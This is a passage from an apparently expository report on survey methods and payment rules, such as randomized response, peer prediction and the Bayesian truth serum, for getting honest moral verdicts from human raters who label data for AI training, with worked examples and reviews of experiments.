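| Cheating on the six, crosswise | 6% | 14% | 47% | 12% | 86% |

Without the tax records, a researcher in Uganda who assumed that the highest estimate reflected the most honest answers would have chosen randomized response. Its estimate was the closest to the true rate, but more than half of the increase over the direct question came from firms that had paid their taxes. Its accuracy was 57%, no better than assuming that every firm complied. Markhof and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of the tasks, and they found in a follow-up experiment that making a task slightly more complex caused many more errors. (For the list experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues give a false positive rate of about 18% in their text and 16% in their table. The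 lower figure fits the other results better.)

The British list experiment shows that comparing averages can mislead even when the true average is known. It estimated that 14% had not voted, which was closer to the true 13% than the direct question's 10%. But it missed more non-voters than the direct question did and wrongly counted more voters as non-voters, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. The errors did not cancel out in New Zealand, where the list experiment estimated that 10% had not voted. The true figure was 6%, and the direct question gave 4%. Bursztyn and colleagues report evidence that people in these experiments gave a reasonable-looking number without fully engaging with the task. Kuhn and Vivyan report that standard checks did not detect the problem.

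The dice experiments come closest to paid labeling because they used workers from an online marketplace. When nobody could catch them, only 10% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. Two other forms of randomized response produced admission rates of 9% and 15%, neither a significant improvement. The crosswise method raised the rate to 28%, but it also counted 11% of honest workers as cheats. Random answers produce a 50% admission rate under this method, so its false positives in both games could be explained if about a fifth to a quarter of the honest workers answered at random. Höglinger and Jann could not establish the cause but suspect confusion.

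They also asked the same workers about shoplifting and tax evasion, but had no records to check those answers against. On these questions, all three hidden methods produced significantly higher rates than the direct question. Researchers running a conventional study would have stopped there and reported a success.

Some checks against known facts have had better results. In a Dutch study from 2000, everyone in the sample had committed social security fraud. Between 19% and 25% admitted it when asked directly, compared with 43% to 49% under randomized response. But because everyone was guilty, the study could not detect false positives, and anyone who said "yes" out of confusion was counted as honest.

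In a more relevant success, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on abortion. Methods that hid individual answers came closer to the official result than direct questions did, according to Poliscidata's summary, *Direct Questions Fall Short, But Indirect Techniques Offer Better Results*. I take this as evidence that people conceal moral positions and that hiding their answers can help. Still, the benchmark was a vote total, so errors could have canceled out, as they did in Britain.

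### When protection raises suspicion

Privacy devices can also make people less candid. In several of the nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018), randomized response produced lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions. In one experiment, more than half of the participants had cheated while grading their own tests. The estimated rate was 27% with direct questions and 3% with randomized response.

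In another experiment, on people who had lied about where they were, the estimate was −26%. A negative figure means that fewer people said "yes" than chance alone should have produced. For example, if a coin flip requires half of 100 people to say "yes" and only 40 do, the formula gives −20%.

John and colleagues found that people with nothing to confess avoided saying "yes" because they feared it would be taken as a confession. The problem disappeared when the conduct was admirable or merely described as admirable, and it shrank after a small change designed to ease the fear. Bursztyn and colleagues also read these experiments as evidence that the device makes a question seem more sensitive, which puts people on their guard. They warn that list experiments and heavily emphasized promises of anonymity may do the same. A developer who introduces the sandwich case with three paragraphs about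 confidentiality may convince raters that the case is more dangerous than they had thought.

Tom, who sincerely thinks the employee acted wrongly, could have this problem too. When the coin lands tails, he has to click "acceptable", which he doesn't believe and wouldn't want anyone to think he believes. If he refuses, the developer will overestimate how many raters condemn the act.

Better explanations may not solve this. In experiments that Coutts and Jann published in 2011, more than 79% of respondents said they had completely understood the instructions for randomized response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to protect them fully.

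People who do trust the protection may still use it to lie. When the researchers could see the die, 71% of cheats admitted cheating when asked directly, compared with 41% to 55% under the three methods that hid individual answers. The differences were at most marginally significant, but Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheats who would otherwise have felt obliged to tell the truth used the protection to avoid doing so.

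### From conduct to verdicts

Except for the referendum study, these studies ask people about their own behavior, which can be checked against records. There is no comparable record for moral verdicts, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate for them.

The findings about confusion probably carry over, because confusion, such as miscounting statements, depends more on the procedure than on the subject. The findings about concealment are less likely to carry over at full strength, because a rater who excuses the employee usually risks much less than a firm that admits evading tax. If raters conceal less, a hidden method removes less bias but still causes as much confusion and needs as many extra raters. The bias may be modest even in ordinary surveys. Poliscidata's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys* describes a review of three decades of list experiments, which found that the bias is often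 below 10 percentage points.

Neither method removes the effect of self-image, because a rater who has convinced herself that the act is wrong will sincerely say so when the coin lands heads. The methods also don't help with Joel, who will rush through the extra instruction.

In principle, a developer could still train a reward model on randomized answers. Höglinger and Jann note that modified statistical methods can fit models to such data because the researcher knows how often chance determines the answer. The developer could apply the same correction to the reward model if raters follow the coin toss. Auditing is a more realistic use. A developer could ask some raters directly and others by a method that hides their individual answers, then compare the two groups to estimate how much raters conceal across the whole project.

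Such an audit would need a check for raters who misunderstand or disobey the instructions. The developer could include a case with an obvious answer, such as an employee who locks a colleague in the freezer for fun. With the coin method, about half the raters should say this was wrong. If 60 out of 100 do, some have probably refused to click "acceptable" when the coin flip required it. In a list experiment, adding "The employee may lock a colleague in the freezer for fun" should leave the average count unchanged, so any rise beyond sampling noise is error.

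## The theory of paying for honest answers when no answer can be checked

Hiding raters' answers removes a reason to perform, but it doesn't give raters a reason to be honest. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that do. They call a rule incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each person's best strategy, given stated assumptions about the others. Such a rule is easy to write when the developer can look up the right answer later. In the sandwich case there is no right answer to look up, so the payment has to depend on what other raters say.

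### Paying raters to agree

The simplest rule pays a rater $1 if her verdict matches that of another rater chosen at random. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) calls this output agreement. Under this rule, a rater maximizes her expected pay by giving the verdict she thinks is most common.

Suppose crowds of raters come in two equally common kinds. In a strict crowd, 90% privately think the employee's act was wrong, and in a divided crowd, 50% do. Everyone knows this, but nobody knows which kind of crowd they are in, so a rater who has not yet read the case expects 70% of the others to think the act wrong.

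Marta's own view is evidence about which kind of crowd she is in. She finds the act acceptable, as would half of a divided crowd but only a tenth of a strict one, so she should put the chance that her crowd is divided at five in six. She now expects 57% of the others to think the act wrong. Tom, who thinks it wrong himself, expects 76%.

If Marta cares only about money and the others answer honestly, she earns 57 cents on average for clicking "wrong" and 43 cents for giving her real opinion, so she clicks "wrong". Tom does the same. Once every rater has worked this out, "wrong" always matches and earns the full dollar, and the developer gets the same labels whether the raters are divided or strict.

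Factual questions have the same problem. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert paid for agreeing with others would expect to earn more by saying Florida.

### Peer prediction

Marta's view changed her expectations. Before she read the case, she expected 30% of the others to find the act acceptable, and afterwards she expected 43%. She still expects her opinion to be in the minority, but a payment rule can reward the increase from 30% to 43%.

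One way is to pay more for matching on answers that raters rarely give. If the developer divides the dollar by each answer's usual frequency, a match on "wrong" pays $1.43 and a match on "acceptable" pays $3.33. Marta now expects $1.44 from answering honestly and $0.81 from clicking "wrong". Tom expects $1.08 from answering honestly and $0.81 from clicking "acceptable". Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 rule that uses this principle.

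*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, the more general method that gave the field its name. The designer turns each rater's verdict into a forecast of another rater's verdict and pays according to how good the forecast was. In the example, "acceptable" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "wrong" with probability 57%, and "wrong" becomes a forecast of 76%. A common score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what the other rater actually said. On average, Marta scores −0.68 if she reports honestly and −0.77 if she doesn't, while Tom scores −0.55 and −0.63. The designer can add a constant so that no rater owes money, and can multiply the scores so that the gain from honesty is large enough to matter to raters.

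However, these forecasts require the designer to know how raters' private views are distributed, and a developer who already knew this about raters' moral verdicts would have much less need to ask for them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a rule that does without this knowledge, the Bayesian truth serum (BTS). Each rater gives a verdict and also predicts what percentage of raters will give each verdict. The rule then rewards verdicts that turn out more common than the group predicted. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, writes the score of rater $r$ as

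$$u^r = \sum_{k=1}^{m} x_k^r \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k^r}{\bar{x}_k}$$

where

- $m$ is the number of possible answers and $k$ stands for any one of them;
- $x_k^r$ is 1 if rater $r$ chose answer $k$ and 0 otherwise;
- $\bar{x}_k$ is the fraction of all raters who chose answer $k$;
- $y_k^r$ is the fraction that rater $r$ predicted would choose answer $k$;
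- $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$.

The first sum is the information score. Only the term for the answer the rater chose counts, and it is positive if that answer was more common than predicted. The second sum is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose that 60% of raters say "wrong" and that everyone had predicted 75%. "Wrong" gets an information score of ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and "acceptable" gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. All raters get the same prediction score, −0.05, because they made the same prediction. "Acceptable" therefore scores higher overall, because more raters chose it than the group predicted.

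The case for honesty depends on raters predicting different percentages, as real raters would. Marta expects 43% of the others to find the act acceptable, but she knows that raters like Tom expect only 24%. The group's average prediction for "acceptable" will therefore probably be too low, so she can expect to score well by giving her real opinion. Tom can reason the same way about "wrong". The average information scores below assume the strict and divided crowds described earlier, a large group, and honest answers from everyone else.

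| Rater's real view | Score for saying "wrong" | Score for saying "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (Marta) | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Wrong (Tom) | 0.03 | −0.45 |

Prelec proved that this holds in general. Under his assumptions, honest verdicts and predictions form a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so a rater who expects everyone else to be honest expects to earn less by being dishonest.

### What the theorem assumes

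Prelec's proof needs an infinitely large group, which in practice means a large one. Three verdicts per case are too few. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, describe a later version of BTS that works with small groups, but raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer every time, whatever they think.

The raters must also start from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed (a common prior, in economics), and each must treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Marta did both when she worked out which kind of crowd she was in. A rater who thinks "I'm odd about food and nobody else sees it this way" learns nothing about the crowd from her own opinion, so the theorem doesn't show that she would gain by reporting it.

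The assumption that raters care only about maximizing their score fits moral judgments worst. Marta also wants to look respectable to the firm that employs her. In the table, honesty earns her 0.39 points more than clicking "wrong". If a point is worth ten cents, that is about four cents, and she may well value looking respectable more than that. A developer could pay more per point, but would have to guess how much each rater values their reputation.

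Even the claim that raters want the highest average score is a simplification, because experimenters often give a bonus to the top scorers, and a rater just below the cutoff might do better by gambling than by answering honestly. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard, that honesty should give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any cutoff as any other strategy. They found that no existing rule met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does for questions with two answers.

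Raters would also have to believe that honesty pays, but most never see the scoring formula. Experimenters usually tell them only that truthful answers score higher. Results with human participants are mixed. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) reports a recent trial in which people paid under the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) agreed less with socially undesirable statements than people on ordinary pay did.

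### When performing pays

In the earlier example, 60% of the group said "wrong" and everyone had predicted 75%. If another 20 raters in every hundred click "wrong" for the sake of appearances, the share rises to 80%, but the predictions stay at 75% because nobody foresaw the change. "Wrong" now scores ln(0.80/0.75) = 0.06 and "acceptable" scores ln(0.20/0.25) = −0.22, so the raters who performed score higher than those who told the truth.

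This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that raters are honest and care only about their scores. But the developer wanted the payments to prevent performative answers. The outcome also depends on how well raters predict one another's performance. If they had predicted that 85% would answer "wrong", "acceptable" would have scored 0.29 and "wrong" −0.06. BTS compares raters' answers with the answers other raters predicted, so private opinions affect the scores only by influencing those answers and predictions.

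Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. If all the raters toss coins and predict an even split, both answers earn an information score of zero, and no single rater can gain by reading the case. Prelec's theorem excludes this outcome from the *strict* equilibria because a rater who answered honestly would score no worse, though she would have spent time reading. If everyone swapped the two labels, so that "wrong" meant "acceptable", the scores would be the same as under honesty. Prelec notes this exception to his claim that the honest equilibrium is unique.

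The original form of peer prediction has a worse version of the problem. If every other rater says "wrong" regardless of the case, a rater who does the same scores −0.28 in the example above, which is better than the −0.55 Tom could expect when everyone was honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh report the general result that always giving one fixed answer can be an equilibrium that pays more than answering truthfully.

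### What thinking earns

None of these rules depends on how a rater reached a view. Joel's four-second verdict is the view he has, so he earns the reward for honesty by reporting it. Priya has no view, which is common among raters according to Ghafouri and colleagues, so paying her for honesty can't elicit one.

Prelec proved that when everyone is honest, a rater's BTS score equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual distribution of opinions, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Raters therefore earn more when they know more about what the others think. Thinking about food waste for five minutes will raise Joel's pay only if it tells him something about the other raters' opinions. If they all answered as quickly as he did, his first reaction is probably a better guide to those opinions than longer thought.

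A related use of the method, which picks out correct answers to factual questions, gives some reason for optimism. Prelec and his co-authors asked Americans whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 67% wrongly said yes. On average, people had predicted that 77% would, so "no" was more popular than expected. Those who knew the right answer could foresee that most others would get it wrong. People who have thought hard about a moral case might likewise foresee the hasty verdict, which would make their own verdict surprisingly popular. But people with an odd and ill-considered opinion can also know that they are in the minority, and we can't check a moral verdict the way we can check a state capital in an atlas.

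Dasgupta and Ghosh tackled effort directly. In their model, a rater chooses whether to work on each case and then what to report. They pay her for agreeing with another rater on the same case, minus the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$R = A - B$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the two raters agree on the case and 0 if they don't. $B$ is the rate at which they would agree if each answered at random, in the same proportions of "wrong" and "acceptable" as in their own answers to other cases. If both always say "wrong", $A$ and $B$ are both 1 and the reward is zero. If either tosses a coin, the average reward is also zero.

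Careful raters earn more on average. Suppose half the acts in a batch are wrong, and a careful rater judges each act correctly 80% of the time. Two careful raters agree on the same case with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Chance agreement is 0.50, so the average reward is 0.18 points. In general, if careful raters are right with probability $p$ and a share $P$ of the acts are wrong, the average reward is $2(2p-1)^2P(1-P)$. (The derivation in the paper drops the factor of 2, which doesn't affect the conclusions.) If a rater values the effort of careful reading at five cents, the developer must pay at least 28 cents per point to make that effort worthwhile.

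Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort followed by honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. It becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is even a small chance that each case also goes to a trusted rater, who reports honestly and is right more often than not. These guarantees are stronger than those of BTS, but they assume that every case has a true answer. Marta and Tom both thought carefully and disagreed, so under this assumption at least one of them made an error. The model also assumes that a rater who makes no effort answers as if tossing a coin, but Joel's snap judgment was a reaction to the words "company rules", and many other people would react the same way.

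### The cheap signals objection

Gao and colleagues based a general objection on this point. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student is supposed to judge the quality of the argument but can see the length, formatting and grammar at a glance. These "cheap signals" let graders agree without reading. In Kong and Schoenebeck's illustrative model of a similar case, graders always perceive an essay's length correctly, its writing 90% of the time and its quality 70% of the time. Two graders will therefore agree about length every time, about writing 82% of the time and about quality only 58% of the time.

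The same thing can happen under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Suppose half the cases in a batch mention a broken rule, and 90% of the time hasty raters answer "wrong" if a case mentions one and "acceptable" if it doesn't. Two hasty raters agree on 82% of cases, so each earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, compared with 0.18 for careful raters. Hasty raters also finish sooner. If the considered verdict is unrelated to whether the case mentions a broken rule, a careful rater among hasty ones earns nothing.

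Gao and colleagues proved that no "universal" payment rule can avoid this. A universal rule works for any group of three or more raters, and the designer can run it without knowing how raters' views are distributed. For every such rule, there are situations in which all raters would be better off if they all reported a signal that takes little effort to obtain. The proof is that payments depend only on the reports, so raters earn the same for two signals that are equally predictable from one rater to the next, and they prefer the one that takes less effort.

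The original BTS and the 2005 version of peer prediction are not universal in this sense, and the proof doesn't cover them. BTS has a similar weakness, though. In the version given above, the group's scores always average zero, so raters who all report their gut reactions earn as much on average as raters who all think first and report considered verdicts.

For moral judgments, the objection applies if gut reactions agree more than considered verdicts do, which will vary from case to case. Reflection might bring people together over the freezer prank, where one side has few arguments, and divide them over the sandwiches. The respectable answer can also serve as a low-effort signal, since Marta and Priya could both answer "wrong" without either believing it.

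*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from chatbot training. Raters can judge how authoritative a reply sounds much more easily than whether it is true. If they coordinate on tone, they may train the chatbot to make things up confidently.

### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose having trusted evaluators judge a small share of the cases. The developer pays a rater for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on those cases and a fixed amount for every other case. A rater's pay no longer depends on what other raters do, so honest effort can be the best choice even for someone who expects everyone else to cheat.

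The developer has to check enough cases that the expected extra pay for careful work covers the effort it takes. Suppose a match with the trusted report pays $1, careful raters match it 75% of the time, hasty raters match it 55% of the time, and raters value the extra effort of being careful at two cents per case. Careful raters then earn an extra 20 cents on average for each checked case, so the developer has to check at least a tenth of the cases.

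Gao and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of their model, using any universal peer-prediction rule they knew of for the unchecked cases increases the number of checks needed. Peer prediction rewards raters for using the same signal as the group, so if the group has settled on a low-effort signal, checks must be frequent enough to make raters abandon it.

Xu and colleagues object that this result depends on how the model sets payments. The model fixes the reward for a checked case at $1, but a developer who raised it to $10 could check one case in a hundred instead of one in ten. In their simulations, paying for simple agreement motivated moderately hard work as cheaply as checking more than 60% of all tasks against the truth. But the simulated raters reported whatever they saw, and when they made no effort they saw random noise. The simulations therefore left out both strategic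 conformity and signals that take little effort to observe, and Xu and colleagues accept that such signals may still be grounds for a strong criticism.

In moral cases, it is also unclear whom to trust. A trusted report on the sandwich case is someone's moral opinion, so raters paid for agreeing with it learn to guess that opinion, as they do with test questions that have fixed answers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions whose answers later become known, such as whether a road was congested, and giving more weight to workers who turn out to be right. A developer of moral data could borrow part of this idea by spot-checking only what raters say about the facts of a case. That would reward Joel for reading to the end, whatever he concluded.

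### Paying for what the gut leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck propose using the difference between careful and hasty raters. They assume that raters who put in more effort can predict the answers of those who put in less, but not the reverse. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine also knows that most people will say Florida. Their rules let a rater report both her own answer and the answer she expects from someone less careful, and pay more for information that is harder to get. For example, a rater could report that an act was acceptable and that anyone who skimmed the case would say "wrong".

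This would pay Joel to think again, as long as some other raters have done so too. The developer must also know which kind of answer is deeper, or have enough data to work it out. Few people would dispute that quality matters more than grammar in an essay. But Tom might reasonably say that the lenient verdict is the shallow one, because it comes from sympathy for the employee and ignores what happens when staff can take home whatever they don't sell.

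Another approach is to measure the low-effort signal and stop paying for it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed such a rule for workers who copy their answers from a chatbot. The developer first asks a chatbot to label the cases. The rule works much like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, except that it estimates chance agreement from cases that have the same chatbot label. Among the cases that the chatbot calls "toxic", for example, two workers who judge for themselves still tend to agree about which ones really are. Two workers who copied the chatbot agree about as often on different cases as on the same one, so they earn close to nothing.

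To test the rule, Zhang and colleagues took real data on toxic comments and on preferences between chatbot replies, and replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. In the preference data, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under a similar rule that ignored the chatbot's labels. In the toxicity data, the improvement was much smaller, from 89% to 91%.

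A developer could adapt this to snap judgments by asking a separate group to answer in four seconds and using their verdicts in place of the chatbot's. It would be less useful against performative answers. In the data, conditioning on one set of chatbot labels did not remove all the correlation between chatbot answers, so the rule's strongest guarantee did not apply. The weaker guarantee covers only workers who either report their real view or skip the work. Zhang and colleagues consider other strategies impractical, such as working out a view and then saying "yes" if either that view or the low-effort signal is "yes". Marta does almost exactly this by saying "wrong" if she thinks the act was wrong or if "wrong" is the respectable answer.

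### Raters who start from different beliefs

The assumption of a common prior is hard to defend for raters from different countries and traditions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) relaxes it and applies peer prediction to AI models instead of people. Several models answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it can be much weaker than the others, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without and then with a second model's answer in view. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In the paper's experiments, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters.

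With a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium of this scheme, and no other equilibrium pays better. Qiu and colleagues then let every participant and expert have a different prior, provided that all the priors come from the same population and don't differ without limit. If the pool is large, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium, in the sense that nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by lying. A lie that would work against one person's beliefs is a poor bet against a large and varied crowd. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

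$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

where $I_0$ limits how much one person's answer can reveal about another's, $L_0$ limits how far two people's priors can differ, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers.

For a question with two answers, with $I_0$ and $L_0$ both equal to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,300 participants and the same number of experts. This number is sufficient, but smaller groups may also work. However, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is too large for the sandwich case. Honesty gained Marta only 0.09 in the peer prediction example, which used the same kind of score, so a possible gain of 0.1 from lying could cancel it out. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.01 raises the requirement to about 17,500 of each. A developer can run a small model that many times, but can't put every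 moral case to 17,500 people.

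## Trials of payments for honesty

Even if honest answers provably earn more on average, people may not respond to the payment. Early trials of the Bayesian truth serum (BTS), which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, were mostly favorable. Two later trials were registered reports, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data, and neither found the expected benefit.

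### Recognizing things that don't exist

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people which names, scientific terms and other items they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Some learned that the third with the highest Bayesian truth serum (BTS) scores would receive $25 each. In the comparison group, a third of participants received $25 at random. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie. The second experiment, with 117 students, raised the reward for claiming to recognize an item to 25 cents, paid BTS participants for each answer according to its score, and showed them the payments after every item.

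The table shows the share of invented items that participants claimed to recognize.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 20% | 24% |
| Ordinary pay plus a reward for each claim | 42% | 55% |
| BTS | 14% | 13% |
| BTS plus a reward for each claim | 14% | 16% |

Participants under BTS recognized 57% of the real items in the first experiment, compared with 58% under ordinary pay, so they were not just saying "no" to everything. They also spent about a minute longer on the survey, so some of the improvement probably came from greater care. BTS might therefore help hasty raters like Joel.

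Paying for honesty did not correct sincere mistakes. More than half of the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) group in the second experiment claimed to recognize "interjunction", an invented grammatical term, probably because it looks like "interjection".

Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments came closer to a moral choice. They asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In a binding vote, 44% voted to give, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. Adding BTS payments to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47%, or 50% among people who had already practiced with BTS on another task. People apparently exaggerate their generosity when it costs nothing, and a reward for honesty can reduce the exaggeration. But the four groups averaged fewer than 30 people each, and Weaver and Prelec note that a similar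 trial by Barrage and Lee in 2010 found that BTS removed only part of the exaggeration.

### Psychologists, coins and dice

In 2012 Prelec and two colleagues reported on a survey that asked 2,155 psychologists at American universities about ten questionable research practices, including falsifying data. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay individuals by score. Instead they promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and told some that more truthful answers would increase the donation.

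BTS raised admissions of two practices. The share who admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Admissions of the other eight practices did not change significantly after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The researchers had no records of what the psychologists had done, so they had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. That assumption can fail badly, as the Ugandan tax survey showed. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the increase here, because random clicking would also have raised admissions of leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper, and those stayed at about 27%. Developers could also use donations to charity to reward honesty without linking a payment to a rater's name.

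Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), used tasks where they knew what the average honest answer would be. They asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times in private, and paid an extra cent for every head reported. Honest workers would have reported about 50% tails. Workers on ordinary pay reported 43%, and workers under Bayesian truth serum reported 47%.

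Another 3,007 workers rolled dice and earned a cent for each point. BTS again brought the reports closer to what fair dice would produce, although workers still reported too many high rolls. Frank and colleagues also raised ordinary pay to match what BTS participants could expect to earn, but this did not make workers more honest.

### Philosophical cases and a failed replication

The philosopher Philipp Schoenegger tried BTS on questions more like those developers ask raters. In his 2021 study, 402 online participants judged seven short cases from experimental philosophy, a field that surveys people's reactions to philosophical examples. Answers under BTS differed significantly from answers under ordinary pay in four of the seven cases.

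This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Some answers moved toward the middle of the scale and others toward the ends, so it is unclear whether they became more honest. The main statistical test also ignored chance variation in the ordinary-pay group's answers. A test that allowed for chance in both groups found differences in only two cases. Even on the main test, answers did not change significantly in the more clearly moral cases, such as whether it is permissible to torture a terrorist to find a bomb, or whether a woman with a brain tumor is responsible for crashing her car into her neighbor's.

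*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) repeated the experiment with 706 people in the UK. This time, answers did not differ significantly between BTS and ordinary pay in any of the seven cases, although one case only just missed the threshold. The study was large enough to detect effects about as large as those Schoenegger first reported, but it could easily have missed smaller ones.

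Two further groups tested parts of the method separately. One group predicted other people's answers, as BTS requires, but had no chance of a bonus. The other learned that the top third of participants by "quality" score would earn a bonus, with no mention of truth. A few differences between groups appeared in one or two cases, but none held up in a test that allowed for chance in both groups. Schoenegger and Verheyen suggest that predicting other people's answers may itself lead participants to think again, by making them consider other opinions. Their evidence for this is weak, but a developer could test it cheaply by asking raters for predictions without changing their pay.

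The replication may have failed because anonymous participants with nothing at stake were already giving their real opinions about torture, leaving BTS nothing to correct. The failure therefore does not prove that BTS cannot correct performative judgments.

### When answers became more respectable

Neville and Williams chose ten statements that people might be embarrassed to endorse, including "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups" and "Doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people". They recruited 877 people from six mainly English-speaking countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research, to rate each statement on a five-point scale. The ratings added up to between 10 and 50, and a higher total meant more agreement with views that the researchers considered socially undesirable. They predicted that BTS would raise the totals by making people more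 willing to admit to such views.

All participants could earn £1 for completing two sessions, and all predicted how others would answer. The 295 people on ordinary pay received nothing more. Another 289 were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and the top half of scorers in each session would earn an extra 50 pence, paid at the end. The remaining 293 had the same offer, but those who earned a bonus in the first session received it before the second. Neville and Williams hoped this early payment would make the promise more believable.

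The average total was 25.0 under ordinary pay, 23.1 under BTS, and 22.9 under BTS with the early payment. BTS therefore *lowered* agreement by about two points, or 0.36 standard deviations ($d = -0.36$). The early payment made no significant difference. (The paper also reports a "mean difference" of −0.68, which is easy to mistake for the gap between the averages. It is a scaled contrast that gives the groups weights of −2, 1 and 1, and with those weights it equals a third of the gap.)

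Neville and Williams offer two main explanations. The first is that BTS made people perform more. Participants knew the researchers would examine their answers, so they may have given the ones they thought the researchers wanted. The second is that a bonus of up to £1 may have been too small to make up for the discomfort of admitting an unpopular opinion.

The other explanation is that the researchers misjudged which answers were undesirable. One statement was "Younger people are usually more productive than older people at their jobs". About two-thirds of the participants were between 25 and 44, and many may have seen agreement as the normal answer. If so, the lower agreement under BTS could mean people thought harder or answered more honestly. Response times give this little support. People under BTS without the early payment took longer than those on ordinary pay in the first session,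 but the researchers found no other significant differences in time.

Some people on ordinary pay may also have been agreeing with statements out of habit, and BTS may have made people read more carefully. Answers differed significantly between groups on only four of the ten statements, and on all four, people under BTS leaned more toward disagreeing. Three of these statements expressed an undesirable view. The fourth was "Men are not particularly discriminated against", where the researchers counted *disagreement* as undesirable. Agreement raised the total on nine of the ten statements, so less habitual agreement would lower it even if nobody became more or less honest. Four statements are too few to settle the matter, but the result is not clear evidence that BTS made people perform.

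A developer testing BTS on moral cases could just as easily misjudge which answers raters are ashamed of.

### The effect of announcing a truth detector

Neville and Williams told participants that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth-telling". Frank and colleagues, Schoenegger, and Schoenegger and Verheyen used almost the same words. This claim exaggerates what BTS can do. Weaver and Prelec point out that a low score on one question doesn't show that the person lied, although they found that people with low total scores over 60 items tended to say they recognized more of the invented ones.

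People who believe a promise to reward honesty may change their answers whatever formula sets the bonuses. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the survey of psychologists, the coin flips and both studies of philosophical cases, participants saw no scores or payments until they had finished, so the formula could not affect their answers. Their experience would have been the same if the researchers had secretly awarded the bonuses by lottery. These trials could therefore test the effect of promising to reward honesty, but not whether the scoring rule works.

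The coin flips show this especially clearly, because the scoring rule gave workers no reason to report them honestly. In theory, BTS rewards honesty because people's opinions are evidence about what others think, but one person's coin flip is no evidence about anyone else's. If everyone reported honestly and predicted an even split, heads and tails would both score zero, and reporting heads would still earn an extra cent. The increase in tails therefore probably came from the announcement. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the effect when scores are hidden, and that "the threat of an angry god" might work as well.

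Weaver and Prelec tested a more ordinary appeal to conscience, an oath to tell the truth. In an experiment with 70 people, one group signed the oath and the other received BTS payments. Both groups also earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. The oath group claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for the BTS group. The oath was therefore not enough to keep people honest when they could earn money by lying. But the BTS group had both the announcement and a payment after each item, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

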